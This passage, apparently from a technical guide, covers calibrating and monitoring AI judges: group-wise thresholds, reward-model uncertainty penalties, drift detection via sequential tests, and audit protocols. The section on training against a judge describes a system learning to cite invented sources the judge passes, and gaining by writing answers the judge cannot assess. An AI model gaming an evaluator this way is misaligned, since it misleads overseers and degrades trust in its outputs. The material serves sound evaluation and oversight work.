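Overall accuracy rises by seven points, while the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 31. The judge is confidently wrong on the smaller group, so the threshold removes more of that group's right verdicts than its wrong ones. The 2020 paper calls this failure "insidious" because the average improves and nobody notices unless they look at each group. It found that selective classification could still work well when the classifier was equally accurate on every group before abstaining. A team can check for equal accuracy on its calibration set.

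In the experiments of *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single threshold exceeded the error limit for at least one group in 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups. The paper's method instead calibrates a separate threshold for each group in a hierarchy that the user supplies, and applies a Bonferroni correction so that all the limits hold at the same time.

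Group thresholds also protect against changes in the mix of groups, without any weights. If selective risk is at most 10% in every group, it is at most 10% in any mix of them. However, group thresholds require more labels. With ten groups, a 10% target and δ = 0.10, each group needs at least 44 accepted items even if the judge makes no errors, or 440 in all, compared with 22 for a single threshold. The method can't protect a group that nobody listed, or one that the team can't identify when an input arrives.

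### Training a system on the judge's verdicts

When a developer trains a system to earn good verdicts from a judge, the training changes the answers that the judge evaluates. Suppose the judge confidently passes every answer that cites an invented source. If 10 of the system's 1,000 answers do this and the judge confidently passes 500 in all, the flaw adds two percentage points to the error rate among those 500. Training rewards whatever the judge passes, so invented sources can spread. If they spread to 300 answers and confident passes rise to 700, this flaw alone makes 43% of those passes wrong. The judge is no worse at catching invented sources than it was before training, but answers that cite them used to be rare.

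Most research on this problem concerns reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that optimisation leads to, and that good predictions on the original data don't ensure this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the problem as distribution shift. The reward model learns from the starting system's outputs, but training moves the system steadily away from them. The paper proposes repeatedly retraining the reward model on the same labels, with more weight on examples the current system would be likely to produce. In its experiments, this led to a higher final reward than standard training, which stagnated early. Like any reweighting, the method depends on the old data containing examples similar to the new outputs.

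Another approach is to lower the reward where the reward model is unsure. The review gives the general form

r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y),

where r is the estimated reward for response y to prompt x, s measures uncertainty, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a response with a reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 3 ranks below one with a reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a range of plausible rewards and uses the width of the range as s. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for predicting a whole distribution of rewards and derives the adjusted reward from it.

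These penalties resemble abstention and share its main weakness. They discourage outputs the reward model is uncertain about, but do nothing about invented sources when the model is confident in them. The interval method's statistical guarantee also normally requires new outputs to resemble the calibration data, and they resemble it less as training proceeds. A developer therefore still needs people to label samples of the current system's outputs throughout training.

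If a system loses reward when the judge fails its answer but not when the judge abstains, it can gain by writing answers that the judge can't assess.

### A new version of the judge

A new model version, prompt or setting can change both the verdicts and the confidence scores, so the old threshold no longer has a guarantee. *Who Drifted* measured two such changes on about 1,500 chatbot responses and 1,500 summaries. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash moved average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two models gave the same score on only 63% to 84% of items, depending on the criterion. Someone watching only the average could easily miss this change. A stricter prompt for the original model lowered its average score for overall summary quality by 0.23, and the old and new scores matched on only 26% of summaries.

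When the team itself changes the judge, it can run the new judge on the stored calibration items and set a new threshold, because the reference labels are still valid. Wu pins the prompt to a dated version and re-validates the rule for combining results whenever that version changes.

A panel's threshold also depends on how many judges vote. Wu gives an example in which each source supports a true conclusion 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Before any source is consulted, the conclusion has a 20% chance of being true. If two of three sources support it, that probability rises to about 39%. If two of six do, it falls to about 0.1%, because four sources did not support it. A rule of "at least two votes" treats these cases alike, so a team that adds judges to a panel has to recalibrate the threshold.

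Providers can also change a model without notice. To detect this, *Who Drifted* keeps 200 items with human labels and has the current judge score one at random after every five ordinary inputs. The items and their labels never change, so any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

Someone who tests this gap after every new score will eventually see a false alarm. An ordinary rolling test at the 5% level raised false alarms in 75% of the streams of chatbot responses in which nothing had changed. *Who Drifted* uses a test that stays valid however often anyone checks it. The test keeps a running product that starts at 1, and after each observation multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if the judge is unchanged. In that case, the chance that the product ever reaches M is at most 1/M, by Ville's inequality.

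The test detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries, with false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams. (Another table in the paper gives 97% for chatbot responses, probably because it leaves out two alarms that came before the change.) With only 50 labelled items and one check in every 20 inputs, the test detected the switch in 7% of runs. Even the stronger set-up took a median of about 500 inputs to raise the alarm, so where the provider supplies a model identifier, checking it on every call is a better first defence.

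### Auditing the verdicts in use

To detect a change in the inputs, people have to label a random sample of the cases on which the judge returns a verdict, preferably before seeing the verdict. Re-scoring a fixed set of items can't detect such a change.

The same kind of sequential test works for these audits. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the team wants to notice a rise to 20%. It starts a score W at 1, doubles it for each wrong verdict, and multiplies it by 8/9 for each right one. At a true risk of 10%, the average factor is

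0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

After n audits with k errors, W = 2ᵏ(8/9)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If the team raises an alarm when W reaches 20, the chance of ever raising one is at most 5% while the risk stays at or below 10%. With 50 audits a week, the limits are as follows.

| End of week | Verdicts audited | Errors that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 11 |
| 2 | 100 | 19 |
| 3 | 150 | 26 |
| 4 | 200 | 33 |

If selective risk is 20% from the start, the test has a more than 60% chance of raising an alarm by the end of week 2 and more than 90% by the end of week 4. A rise to 15% would take about four months of continuous testing to detect, so a team that cares about smaller rises needs different factors or more audits. The test should also restart every four weeks, because a long run of correct verdicts would otherwise push W so low that a later problem would take months to detect.

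The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the risk is below 10%, so the four-week total can serve as a separate renewal test, with an expiry date if the judge fails it. Under the exact binomial bound with δ = 0.10, the scope is renewed for another four weeks if the judge makes 14 errors or fewer in 200 audits. With 15 to 32 errors, the judge should abstain until further audits resolve the result. The fixed items also need periodic relabelling, which *Who Drifted* recommends because people's standards can change while the stored labels stay the same.

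### Coverage as a warning sign

Measuring coverage requires no labels, so a team can check it every day. If the judge covered 60% of inputs during calibration and receives 1,000 inputs a week, chance alone moves weekly coverage by about 1.5 points. Weekly coverage of 54% or 66% is therefore a reason for extra audits.

A fall in coverage often means that the inputs have become harder or less familiar. A rise can mean that a system has learned to write what the judge accepts, as in the example of the invented sources. Neither change proves that the error rate has changed. In Jung and colleagues' test on new systems, coverage was eight points lower than in the main experiment, and agreement still met the target. The error rate can also change while coverage stays steady, so audits are needed even then.

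The team should decide in advance what each warning leads to.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New judge version, prompt or setting, or an alarm from the fixed items | Stop returning verdicts; recalibrate on the stored items |
| New system, or one trained on the judge's verdicts | Abstain on its outputs until a labelled sample passes |
| Alarm from the audits | Abstain on the whole scope; collect new labels before setting a narrower one |
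| Coverage outside its normal range | Keep running, with extra audits |
| Expiry date reached without a pass | Abstain until the audits are complete |

An alarm also casts doubt on verdicts the judge has already returned, because the change may have happened at any time since the last renewal. The team should therefore keep a log detailed enough to find those verdicts and mark them again.
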